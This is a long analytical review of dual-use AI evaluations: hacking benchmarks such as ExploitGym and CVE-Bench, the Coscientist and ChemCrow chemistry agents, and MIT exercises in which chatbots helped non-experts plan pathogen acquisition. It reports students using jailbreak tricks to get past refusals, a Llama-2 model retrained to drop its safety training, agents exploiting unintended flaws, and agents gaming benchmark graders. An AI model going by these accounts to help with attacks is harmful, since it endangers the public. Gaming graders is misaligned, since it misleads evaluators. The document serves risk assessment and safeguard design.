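OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reported 90% on CVE-Bench without descriptions, against 87% for the company's previous coding model. The 90% is the average success rate of single attempts over three runs, a more demanding measure than the one used for the 13% result, which allowed five attempts. The agent didn't have the applications' source code either.

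The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems. It also used version 1.0, which had the faulty grading, although version 2.1 had come out in January, according to the agent-benchmark tracker Steel.dev. The vulnerabilities had been public for well over a year, so the model may have seen exploits for some of them in training.

The known grading faults can't explain most of the rise, though. A 90% success rate on 34 tasks is equivalent to about 30.6 solved. The fixes described above affected at most 15 tasks. Suppose OpenAI ran all 15 and every success on them was false:

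(30.6 − 15) ÷ 34 ≈ 46%

Even on this very pessimistic assumption, the score would be more than three times the original 13%.

| Test | Version | Attempts and tasks | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three GPT-4o agents, 2025 | Original | Five attempts at 40 tasks | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 1.0 | Single attempts at 34 tasks | 90% | Not reported |
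| Kimi-K2.5 with a self-revising scaffold, May 2026 | 2.1 | Up to 16 attempts at 40 tasks | 37.5% | 45% |

The last row comes from *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026), which tested an agent that revises its own scaffold after failing. Kimi-K2.5 was the best of the four open models tested. Its score is far below OpenAI's, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the stricter version of the test.

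OpenAI was cautious about the 90% result. Its security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward, and the company noted that weaknesses in web applications usually matter less than those in operating systems. But this result, from a public benchmark built at a university, was one of three that led OpenAI to treat a model as highly capable in cybersecurity for the first time and to release it with extra safeguards.

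### Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym

Cybench, the Stanford benchmark from which Kang's group borrowed an agent, contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors break into purpose-built systems to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Because Cybench is open source, the Illinois group could run a rival agent on its own tasks without guessing at the details of the design. The agent solved only 2.5% of the tasks with descriptions, which the Illinois researchers attributed to its being built for contests with a clear target. BountyBench, a later Stanford benchmark, also has 40 tasks but uses real software, and it estimates the effect of AI attackers and defenders in dollars.

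CyberGym, from Berkeley, is much larger, with 1,507 tasks based on flaws that Google's automated testing service found in real programs. Agents must reproduce a known flaw, usually by making a program crash, but do not need to produce a working exploit. For each flaw, the collection includes an input that triggers it and the developers' fix. These come close to being solutions to the tasks, so the Berkeley group was more open than the Illinois group on this point.

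According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, the best single model scored 17.9% on CyberGym when the benchmark came out in June 2025, and Claude Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. The company thinks the industry should move on to harder tests. The published answer key makes a high score harder to interpret, but it also helped Berkeley researchers build one of those harder tests.

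### ExploitGym

Taking control of a program requires much more than making it crash. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can take control, using 898 tasks. Of these, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, many of them from CyberGym. Another 185 involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 involve the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

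The agent receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run unauthorized code and use that code to retrieve a flag. The university researchers designed the benchmark and the experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with model access and some of the runs.

Each model had one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit and the software's standard defences switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4, released weeks before GPT-5.5, solved 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, counting failures, or about $259 per task solved. That is far more than the $8.80 per success in April 2024, but these tasks are much harder.

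The researchers defined success more carefully than the Illinois group did. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but many of those runs exploited a different flaw from the one in the task. Sometimes an agent found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for others. A second AI agent checked whether each successful run used the intended flaw, and only runs that did counted towards the 157 and 120.

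The researchers checked these AI judges against human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times, and in both errors it gave credit for an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge reviewed the Mythos Preview runs, so that model's count of 157 may be a few too high. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. The gap between the top two models is therefore less certain than the gap between them and the rest.

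The stricter score can be a misleading measure of danger. It suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is, but an attacker doesn't care which flaw gets him in, so the 226 and 210 flags are more relevant to measuring danger. More time also helped Mythos Preview, which kept solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark in runs of up to six hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

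### How far defences and filters helped

Most real software has defences that make flaws harder to exploit, for example by placing parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory. Wang and colleagues turned on these defences and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

| Model | All solved tasks | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 → 45 | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
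| GPT-5.5 | 120 → 21 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 → 3 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Successes fell by 71% for Mythos Preview and 83% for GPT-5.5, but these percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the defences. An agent that solves a hard task once often fails on a second try even if nothing has changed, and the researchers didn't report a second run without defences. They also didn't retry the tasks that a model had failed the first time, some of which it might have solved on a second try. Even so, the four weakest models had no successes against the defences, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

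These defences may be less of an obstacle to newer models. ExploitBench, a separate benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 V8 flaws. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark keeps the normal defences on and awards marks for each stage on the way to full control. OpenAI has since reported a perfect score on it for GPT-6 Astra. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had exploited only 17 V8 flaws with defences on. The benchmarks use different sets of flaws, so the results aren't directly comparable, but ExploitGym's figures from May 2026 are probably a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

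The main ExploitGym experiments ran under OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for verified security researchers, which switch off the companies' usual filters. The researchers then tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters back on. These stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 successful requests to the model, looked around the target and made no progress towards an exploit. The filters were therefore more effective than the software's own defences, which still let 21 exploits through.

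This is encouraging, but the test was easy for the filters because the researchers used the benchmark's ordinary prompt, which states the objective openly. A criminal would try to disguise the request or split it into innocent-looking parts, and the experiment didn't test how well the filters would catch that. The filters also can't stop someone who downloads an open model and runs it on his own computers. And they block honest defenders who ask the same questions, which is why the companies have verified-access programmes.

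Some models also refused tasks without any external filter. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times, so the headline scores slightly understate what those models could do if they always complied.

### ExploitGym's safeguards

The code for ExploitGym is public, under a licence that allows reuse, according to the newsletter kenhuangus. Wang and colleagues took all the flaws from public sources and included only those that the software's developers had already fixed. Many of the 898 flaws may still be one-day vulnerabilities on machines whose owners haven't installed the fixes.

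Some kernel tasks came from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose submissions include full exploits and detailed write-ups. The researchers removed the exploitation details from the write-ups and reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw. The other sources generally supplied a triggering input but no complete attack, so they did not need this cleaning. The cleaning mainly keeps the answers from the agent during the test. It withholds little from an attacker who knows the source, because the original kernelCTF material remains public.

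ExploitGym was also released without a full set of solutions. This was because its authors don't have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the omission shouldn't be counted as withholding for safety. They mention one advantage, that a model can't easily memorise solutions that aren't widely available. However, the highest possible score on ExploitGym is unknown, whereas CVE-Bench's reference exploits show that all of its tasks are solvable. ExploitGym's maximum is at least 239 tasks, the number solved across all the experiments, including the six-hour runs.

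Under the 90-day rule, if an agent finds an unknown flaw or a new technique during testing, the authors promise to follow responsible disclosure and withhold the related material until a patch exists or 90 days have passed. This could matter because the top two models captured 159 flags through flaws other than the intended ones. Some of those flaws were probably already known, since the benchmark uses old versions of software, and the paper gives no count of new ones. A weakness of the rule is that the authors may publish after 90 days even if the developer has done nothing.

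During the tests, agents could reach only a short list of outside sites, mostly for installing software. This reduced the risk to others and the chance that an agent would look up an answer. Such isolation can fail, as it did in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Could a public benchmark train an attacker's agent?

A benchmark provides what anyone would need to improve an attack agent, namely targets to practise on and a way to tell whether each attempt worked. Its grader could supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and developers reinforce what succeeds. CVE-Bench's 40 tasks are few for this purpose, but ExploitGym has 898.

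Fan and colleagues make nearly the same argument, but as a reason for optimism about their method. They write that cybersecurity suits self-improving agents because a simple automatic check can confirm success. On the version of CVE-Bench without descriptions, Kimi-K2.5 solved 20% of the tasks in 16 attempts with a fixed scaffold and 37.5% when it could revise the scaffold between attempts. The team also released the improved agent, so a public benchmark has already helped researchers develop a better public attack tool.

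This is weaker evidence for the danger than it first appears. The Fudan agent changed its scaffold, not the model's weights, and it adapted to one target at a time. Attackers can usually tell whether they have broken into a real website, so they could use the same approach without a benchmark. CVE-Bench gave the team a safe place to develop the method and a fair way to compare it with others, both of which defensive researchers also need.

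The marginal risk also depends on how much work the release saves an attacker. At 5 to 24 hours per task, CVE-Bench represents 200 to 960 hours of labour, some of it spent on reference exploits that the group mostly withheld. Having to repeat that work might deter a lone criminal, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded team. Models are also reducing the labour required. Some ExploitGym tasks had no existing triggering input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce one for each and checked the results by hand. A capable attacker could do the same with other published flaws.

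The benefits of openness have clearer evidence behind them. People found serious errors in CVE-Bench's grading, and the corrections are public. Berkeley researchers built much of ExploitGym from CyberGym. Berkeley RDI, the centre behind ExploitGym, reported in its newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that Anthropic had used the benchmark to evaluate Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has cited both CyberGym and ExploitGym in promoting GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders. Companies have an interest in good scores, so it helps that outsiders can inspect the tests.

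Publishing a benchmark gradually makes it less reliable, because its tasks and answers spread across the web. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of agents taking its own benchmarks and found cases where agents had obtained solutions or gamed the grader. One remedy would be to publish the graders and most of the tasks but keep a random sample of tasks private. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and private tasks would suggest memorisation, and withholding the sample would also give attackers slightly less to train on.

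The case for publishing CVE-Bench is strong. The set is small, the vulnerabilities date from 2024, and the group withheld most of the material that would be directly useful in an attack. The case for publishing ExploitGym is less clear because it offers far more practice on far more valuable targets. Its components were already public, but nobody had packaged them at this scale with a working grader, and an automated training run needs that packaging.

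## Chemistry agents connected to laboratory equipment

Unlike a hacking agent, a model that writes chemical procedures leaves most of the work to a person, who has to obtain the ingredients, carry out the steps and identify the product. Connecting the model to laboratory robots automates some of that work.

Two groups tried connecting chemistry agents to laboratory equipment within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. A group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built Coscientist, and one at the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Rochester in New York State built ChemCrow. Both chose harmless chemistry for their experiments and warned about misuse, but they took different approaches to preventing it.

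### How Coscientist works

Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes described the system, which they then called "the Agent", in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, a preprint dated 11 April 2023. Its central planner, a copy of GPT-4, takes a request in plain English and has four commands, which let it search the web, run calculations, consult equipment documentation and start experiments.

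A second language model handles searches. It turns the planner's question into web queries, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer. The team used the older GPT-3.5 for this because it was much faster and they saw no appreciable loss of quality.

The documentation command supplies information missing from GPT-4's training data, which ended in September 2021. The team converted each section of the robot's manual into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the planner sends a question, the program converts it in the same way and returns the sections whose numbers are closest to the question's.

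Calculations run in an isolated container so faulty code can't damage the computer, and error messages go back to the planner. In one planning task, GPT-4 wrote code that relied on a missing software package. It rewrote the code without the package, got no output, and then added an instruction to print the answer. The experiment command works similarly but sends the code to laboratory equipment. If no suitable equipment is available, the system writes instructions for a person.

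### What the agent did and what people did

The team first tested the agent with food colouring. They asked it to draw simple patterns on a plate of 96 small wells using a liquid-dispensing robot, and it mostly got them right. They then gave it a plate containing three colours and asked it which colour was where. The agent wrote code to analyse measurements of the light each well absorbed, but Stoughton reported in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* that the researchers had to nudge it to think about how colours absorb light.

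The main test was to carry out two well-known reactions used to make medicines, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which join carbon atoms using a palladium catalyst. The researchers gave the robot a plate of ingredients that included alternatives, among them two catalysts and two bases, so the agent had to choose which to combine.

The agent looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. Its first attempt used the wrong name for a device that heats and shakes the samples. The device was released after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised how it worked. The agent checked the manual and corrected the code, which then ran. Chemical analysis showed that both reactions had formed the intended products.

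| Step | Coscientist | People |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | | Asked for the two reactions |
| Finding out how the reactions work | Searched the web, relying mostly on Wikipedia | |
| Obtaining ingredients | | Supplied them, with help from other chemistry groups at the university |
| Choosing ingredients | Picked from those on the plate | Decided what to put on the plate |
| Writing the procedure | Calculated the volumes, wrote the code and corrected it | |
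| Mixing and heating | Controlled the robot through its code | Provided the robot and its plates |
| Checking the product | | Boiko analysed the samples |

Carnegie Mellon University announced that, for the first time, a "non-organic intelligent system" had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment. "Designed" and "planned" seem fair, because the agent made the chemical decisions between the request and the finished code. "Executed" is more generous, because chemists had stocked the agent's bench and a chemist had to find out whether it had succeeded.

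The agent was also less reliable at planning than the successful couplings suggest. When asked to plan the synthesis of a common artificial sweetener, it gave a procedure that would have left a piece off the molecule. Boiko and colleagues thought it could correct this if given a suitable example. Unlike the preprint, the version *Nature* published in December 2023 compared several language models on planning the synthesis of everyday substances. According to Stoughton, only GPT-4 with web search produced an acceptable procedure for one of these, an ordinary painkiller, so success on that task depended on both the model and its tools.

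### The misuse test

In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues tested whether the agent would help with dangerous chemistry by sending it 11 requests for substances taken from US schedules of controlled drugs and from a list of known chemical weapons. They looked only at whether it would do the research and planning, and did not carry out any of the resulting plans in a laboratory.

The agent answered four of the 11 requests (36%) with a procedure, then searched for documentation on how to run it. It refused the other seven, two because it recognised the danger at once and five only after it had searched the web and learned more about the substance.

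The researchers called the four answers alarming, but they were more concerned about the five late refusals. In those cases GPT-4 had not recognised the danger unaided, so its refusal depended on what it happened to read. They warned that a dishonest user could get round some of these refusals, and that the agent was less likely to recognise a new harmful substance.

The test is too small to give a reliable refusal rate. The 95% Wilson interval for four out of 11 is about 15% to 65%, and the 11 substances were not a random sample. The test also used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI and its competitors have replaced their models many times since, so the 36% figure can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

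The test also measured the agent's willingness to answer rather than its competence. The discussion of the four answers doesn't include a chemist's judgment of whether the procedures would work. In the sweetener example, the same agent confidently produced a plan for the wrong molecule, even though the product was harmless and well documented. A wrong procedure for a dangerous substance is still a failure of the safeguards, because the agent should have refused, but it isn't evidence that the agent could have helped anyone make the substance.

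### What the Carnegie Mellon team held back

The April preprint describes the system's design and includes examples of its runs on harmless tasks. The authors wrote that the data, code and prompts "will be released in the later versions of this work due ...".

The preprint meets only part of the standard that Navaie proposed three years later. It lists the withheld material, but its justification is two words long and it gives no route to access. Its promise of release in "later versions" has no date or condition, so a reader could not tell what would have to change before release became safe.

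As with the Illinois agents, withholding the prompts and code probably did little to hinder a capable attacker, because the preprint describes what each module does and how the modules exchange messages. It more clearly hurt science, because other laboratories could read the example runs but couldn't repeat them with the same agent.

The paper reports the misuse test itself less cautiously. It identifies the substances in the 11 requests and shows which ones the agent agreed to plan. In Bostrom's terms this is an attention hazard, though a mild one, since the substances all came from public lists. The paper could have reported only the counts, as it did for the total, and readers would have learned nearly as much about the weakness of the safeguards.

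They also recommended measures that don't depend on secrecy. Specialists would approve sensitive experiments before an agent runs them, and a separate model would screen for potentially harmful structures. They thought it would be safer for an agent to use a fully monitored cloud laboratory, where customers send instructions to a company's robots over the internet, than to control equipment remotely without such oversight. The company can screen customers' instructions regardless of whether the language model refuses harmful requests.

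### ChemCrow's built-in checks

ChemCrow (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) also gives GPT-4 a set of tools, but most of them are specialist chemistry programs. The 2023 version had 13 tools, and the version published in a journal the following year had 18. They include programs that look up a molecule, predict the product of a reaction, propose a synthesis and find the price of the ingredients. GPT-4 writes down its reasoning before each call to a tool.

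One of ChemCrow's tools sends procedures to RoboRXN, an IBM robotic laboratory. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChemCrow used it to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts. RoboRXN often rejects a computer-generated procedure at first, for example because it specifies too little solvent. A person normally fixes such errors, but ChemCrow read the error messages and revised the procedure until RoboRXN accepted it.

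ChemCrow also helped find a new coloured compound. The researchers had it train a model on existing data and suggest a molecule that would absorb light most strongly at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule and measured its peak absorption at 336 nanometres, which the paper described as approximately the desired property.

Coscientist's refusals in the misuse test came from GPT-4 itself. Bran and colleagues instead wrote some of ChemCrow's safeguards into the program. Whenever a user asks for a synthesis, ChemCrow automatically compares the target with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops if it finds a match. It also automatically checks whether the substance is classed as explosive and gives a warning or an error. A third tool summarises the hazards of handling a substance. Before a synthesis starts on the robot, the program asks the user for permission.

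An automatic check has an advantage over a model's judgement because it runs every time and doesn't depend on the model's training data. But it detects only listed substances, so it can miss new ones, a problem the Carnegie Mellon team also found in their agent. Asking the user for permission prevents accidents but doesn't stop a user who means harm. A weakness of the hazard summary is that GPT-4 is allowed to fill gaps in the database from its own knowledge if it says so.

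The journal article illustrates the check on controlled chemicals with a case in which ChemCrow stopped and warned the user. This example shows how the check is supposed to work, but it doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with Coscientist's four in 11.

### A change of mind about the risk

Bran and colleagues warned of "a significant risk of misuse of tools like ChemCrow" in the abstract of their 2023 preprint. The abstract of the 2024 article omits that sentence. In the article, they argue that ChemCrow presents risks similar to those of its individual open-source tools, so extensive mitigation is "not currently essential", though it might become so if someone added riskier tools.

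The ChemCrow paper concedes that a person with access to the same tools could probably have got the same results without the agent. This argument about marginal risk has some merit, because someone who already knows how to use a synthesis planner gains convenience from an agent and perhaps not much else.

But the same article presents ChemCrow as a way to lower barriers for non-experts, and it attributes the poor uptake of chemistry software partly to chemists' lack of computing skills. If combining the tools helps an honest beginner, it should also help a dishonest one, so the article should include the lower barrier in the risks as well as the benefits. A better defence would be that beginners, honest or not, still lack a laboratory.

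The public release of ChemCrow's code reveals little about its developers' view of the risk. It includes the main agent, 12 of its tools, and records of the experiments. The package's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, attributes the omission of the other tools to "API usage restrictions" rather than safety. These restrictions limit how others may use the outside services that ChemCrow calls. The page also includes a warning that the public version won't reproduce the paper's results.

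IBM's limit on access to its RoboRXN platform was probably the most important restriction for safety, because anyone could download the agent, but downloading it did not give them access to the robot. In their acknowledgements, Bran and colleagues thank the RoboRXN team for limited access to the platform, solely to run the syntheses they reported.

### When a model marks the chemistry

Bran and his colleagues also tested whether a language model can grade chemistry answers, which affects how far to trust similar studies. They gave the same tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Human graders and a second copy of GPT-4, told to act as a teacher, then marked the answers.

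In the 2023 version, human graders gave ChemCrow an average of 9.25 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 4.79 for plain GPT-4. The GPT-4 grader rated the two about equally. For the 2024 article, four expert chemists made 56 assessments across 14 tasks. They strongly preferred ChemCrow, while the GPT-4 grader preferred plain GPT-4.

The experts did find plain GPT-4 better on some easy tasks, where it could recall well-known syntheses from its training data. On harder tasks, it wrote fluent answers that looked complete but contained false chemistry. One answer gave steps for making a common cholesterol drug that wouldn't produce the drug. The model acting as the teacher favored these fluent answers because it lacked the knowledge to spot the mistakes, and Bran and colleagues concluded that such a judge couldn't replace experts where facts matter.

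The model judges in ExploitGym did far better and rarely disagreed with human experts. They were much newer, but their task was also easier. They assessed runs in which the agent had already captured a flag, so something the agent did had worked. A chemistry judge that reads a procedure has no comparable evidence that the procedure works.

In research on dangerous chemistry, the studies with the safest designs are the least able to show that a model's help would work. If one model writes hazardous procedures and another grades them, the study may report a high success rate even though most of the procedures counted as successes are plausible but wrong. Using expert graders solves this problem, but they have to be shown the procedures. Running the reactions would show whether the procedures work, but hardly any university could justify doing that with dangerous substances.

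Like the GPT-4 teacher, a beginner can't identify which of two fluent procedures is wrong, and may be injured by following the wrong one.

### Later tests of laboratory safety

Both teams suggested that better tools and better information would make chemistry agents safer. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested part of that claim. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 realistic scenarios. Some of these tasks require the model to list the hazards in a laboratory, and others require it to predict the consequences of an unsafe action.

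The researchers tested 19 models. GPT-4o scored 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions. The highest score on listing hazards was 67.85%, achieved by the small model GPT-4o-mini, partly because it tended to write longer lists, which gave it more chances to name the right hazard. When the researchers made every model list the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it.

The models averaged 70.31% at naming common hazards but only 52.91% at recognising what someone might do wrong with the equipment.

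The researchers then connected ChemCrow to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which made no significant difference overall. Scores on the scenarios rose slightly, while scores on the text questions fell slightly, apparently because ChemCrow sometimes retrieved the wrong information. ChemCrow's automatic checks were built to recognise controlled or explosive substances, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help with hazards such as a badly placed hot plate. But the result counts against the broader hope that giving a model expert tools will make its advice safe.

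The benchmark concerns accidents, so a model could do well on it and still help a poisoner. The models tested are from GPT-4o's generation, which is now old, and newer ones may well score above 70%. A language model also marked at least some of the open-ended answers, a practice the ChemCrow paper had warned against. The marking was easier here, because the judge only had to compare each answer with a list of hazards that experts had reviewed.

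Users' overconfidence is a separate problem, and a better model might make it worse. In a survey that Zhou and colleagues cite, over 10% of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame regularly used language models for the design and details of experiments, and over 30% at least moderately trusted the models' suggestions.

Work from 2026 has shifted its focus from the model's knowledge towards the whole laboratory. According to the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), the risk depends on how much authority an agent has, whether its actions are reversible, and which substances and equipment it can affect. By that standard, Coscientist's coupling reactions were low-risk because the agent could access only the contents of one plate. The same agent would pose a greater risk if it had an account with a chemical supplier, even with the same model and prompts.

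Another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), argues that safety tests on a chatbot aren't valid evidence about the same model once it has tools. Coscientist's misuse test is consistent with this, although the effect was unexpectedly protective, as web search appears to have supplied the reason for five of the seven refusals. Tools can make a model more cautious or more capable, and only testing the complete agent shows which.

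Newer benchmarks address safety. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests models that control laboratory robots. A model succeeds if it identifies hazards, resists unsafe instructions and stays within its limits, even if it doesn't finish the task. *ChemTriage* (2026) has language models review synthesis plans for feasibility and safety before anyone carries them out. This is the right stage for a check, but the check depends on the model being able to spot bad chemistry, which GPT-4 could not do reliably in 2023.

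### From harmless reactions to dangerous ones

Coscientist and ChemCrow showed that an agent could find a published reaction, adapt it to a particular robot and correct its own errors. Looking up a reaction, calculating volumes and writing code involve the same kind of work whether or not the product is dangerous. To that extent, a benign demonstration supports a conclusion about dangerous substances, and the concern expressed in the papers was justified.

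It supports much less about whether someone could make one. The couplings are among the best-documented reactions in chemistry. The ingredients were already on the plate, and the product was a few tiny liquid samples. The preprint's main text reports that the right products formed but gives no yield. That is enough for a proof of concept, but not for anyone who needed a usable quantity. Trained chemists were in charge throughout and had the instruments to check the result.

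A simple calculation illustrates how much a better plan can add. Suppose a harmful project succeeds only if a person has a correct plan, gets the materials and does the practical work competently, and suppose these are independent. Then

*P*(success) = *P*(plan) × *P*(materials) × *P*(practical work)

To use invented numbers, an amateur might have a 50% chance of a correct plan, a 5% chance of getting the materials and a 20% chance of doing the work properly, which gives him a 0.5% chance of success. An agent that always produced a correct plan would double that, but only to 1%. For someone with a 90% chance at each of the two practical stages, the same improvement in planning would raise the chance of success from about 41% to 81%.

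The main concern is people who have a laboratory and practical training but lack the specific knowledge, because experts need an agent's plan less and amateurs can't do much with it. A demonstration by trained chemists in a university laboratory provides little evidence of how many such people there are or how much an agent would help them.

Connecting an agent to laboratory robots can raise an attacker's chance of doing the practical work as well as his chance of having a plan. If a beginner could send an agent's procedure to a remote laboratory that didn't screen requests, he would no longer need manual skill or a fume cupboard. The laboratory would still have to stock the ingredients and accept the order, and its owner can refuse to do either. The owner's screening matters more here than whether an attacker has Coscientist's prompts, and it remains useful when a better model makes those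 prompts obsolete.

It depends on owners continuing to screen. Stoughton reported that Gomes was among the researchers advising the US government on AI safety efforts such as the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Federal AI policy may not last, so laboratories and chemical suppliers can't rely on it in place of their own screening.

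<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: S8, a copy of the Nature article on Coscientist, is not used. The researcher left its use to you because the tool had ruled out the nature.com page and said not to seek it at another address. The section therefore leaves out the Nature version's code-availability statement, any link between release and US regulation (and what the January 2025 revocation meant for it), reviewer access and later code releases. It also does not say whether the preprint's misuse logs were redacted, which the researcher could not confirm. If you clear S8, the points on the Nature version can be added under "What the Carnegie Mellon team held back". -->

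## Classroom and hackathon exercises on pathogen acquisition

In two 2023 biology exercises from Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab, people typed questions into chatbots, read the answers and decided what to ask next. The exercises involved no robots, agents or laboratory work. They therefore concern whether a model can help a person plan something dangerous, and can't show what a model could do by itself.

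### An hour with ordinary chatbots

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described the earlier exercise, held in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they were familiar with the idea of a deliberate pandemic, but they had no relevant technical background.

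Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. They had an hour to get instructions from the chatbots for choosing, designing and acquiring a pathogen likely to cause a pandemic.

The groups ended up with four candidate pathogens, two of which came up in every group. The chatbots also explained a general laboratory method, linked to published protocols, and gave information about suppliers and contract laboratories. According to the abstract, they also explained how to troubleshoot the protocols, but the results section describes no troubleshooting, and according to a later passage, the students had no time to ask for help with a protocol.

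The chatbots gave most of the answers freely, with an occasional reminder not to misuse them. Two groups met some refusals and got around them with tricks that were easy to find online. The third group met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that the usual training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reinforce the good ones, had failed to stop chatbots from sharing dangerous knowledge. This is their best-supported finding, because a few failures are enough to show that a safeguard is unreliable, even without a control group.

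They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. The chatbots had missed a requirement for making one of the four candidates. The authors also thought none of the four was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, because each was either too hard for a non-scientist to make or unlikely to spread well enough. They attributed this mostly to how little scientists yet know about plausible pandemic pathogens. Their main prediction was that chatbots would make such pathogens widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified".

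The methods section describes the study as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. The researchers had no detailed records and wrote the paper from what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so without logs, readers cannot verify whether a given discovery came from a chatbot or a search.

### What the first paper printed and recommended

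Soice and colleagues named the pathogens, described the laboratory method, cited the protocols, and discussed weaknesses in how suppliers check orders so that they could recommend fixes. They did not publish transcripts, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because they lacked detailed records.

They considered publication a tolerable risk partly because the accessible pathogens would probably fail to cause a pandemic even if someone released them. But an estimate elsewhere in the paper suggests that a small chance of a pandemic doesn't make a release tolerable. They calculated that deliberately releasing one of the candidates would kill a million people in expectation, even with only a 5% chance of causing a pandemic and a much lower death rate than in the past.

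A better justification would be that the paper hardly changes the chance of a release. If publication raises that chance by *q*, its expected cost on the authors' own figure is

*q* × 1,000,000 deaths

If *q* were one in 100,000, to take an arbitrary figure, the toll would be ten deaths. The paper would then have to argue that the policies it supports would save more lives than that, which is quite possible. It doesn't estimate *q*, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

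They recommended that outside specialists evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data. By their preliminary assessment, removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk, though they don't explain how they estimated this. They also wanted DNA suppliers to screen all orders and contract laboratories to screen the samples customers send them.

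Two of the five authors, Soice and Esvelt, were affiliated with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Esvelt was also affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which screens DNA orders. The paper discloses these affiliations. Both authors brought expertise, but they also had a reason to welcome a result that supports screening. The paper's recommendation of screening doesn't depend much on that result, however, because screening works on an order whether the customer learned what to buy from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate.

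### A model with its safeguards removed

That autumn the group turned to models whose weights anyone can download. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest such model. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Outside developers had retrained the "Spicy" version to answer without regard to ethics. The researchers put the cost of that retraining at $200 and estimated that training the original model would cost an individual $3 million to $6 million in rented computing.

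The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a particular historical virus. The researchers chose one that they thought had about a 95% chance of failing to spread today, based on conversations with virologists and other specialists.

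The participants had to play a terrorist who openly admits what he wants. The design depended on this instruction because the researchers wanted to know what would happen with a future model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, and no such model existed. Llama-2 reliably refused blatant requests, so it could stand in for the safer model if every request was blatant.

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. The Base model almost always refused, and the Spicy model nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant found the Spicy model much more helpful.

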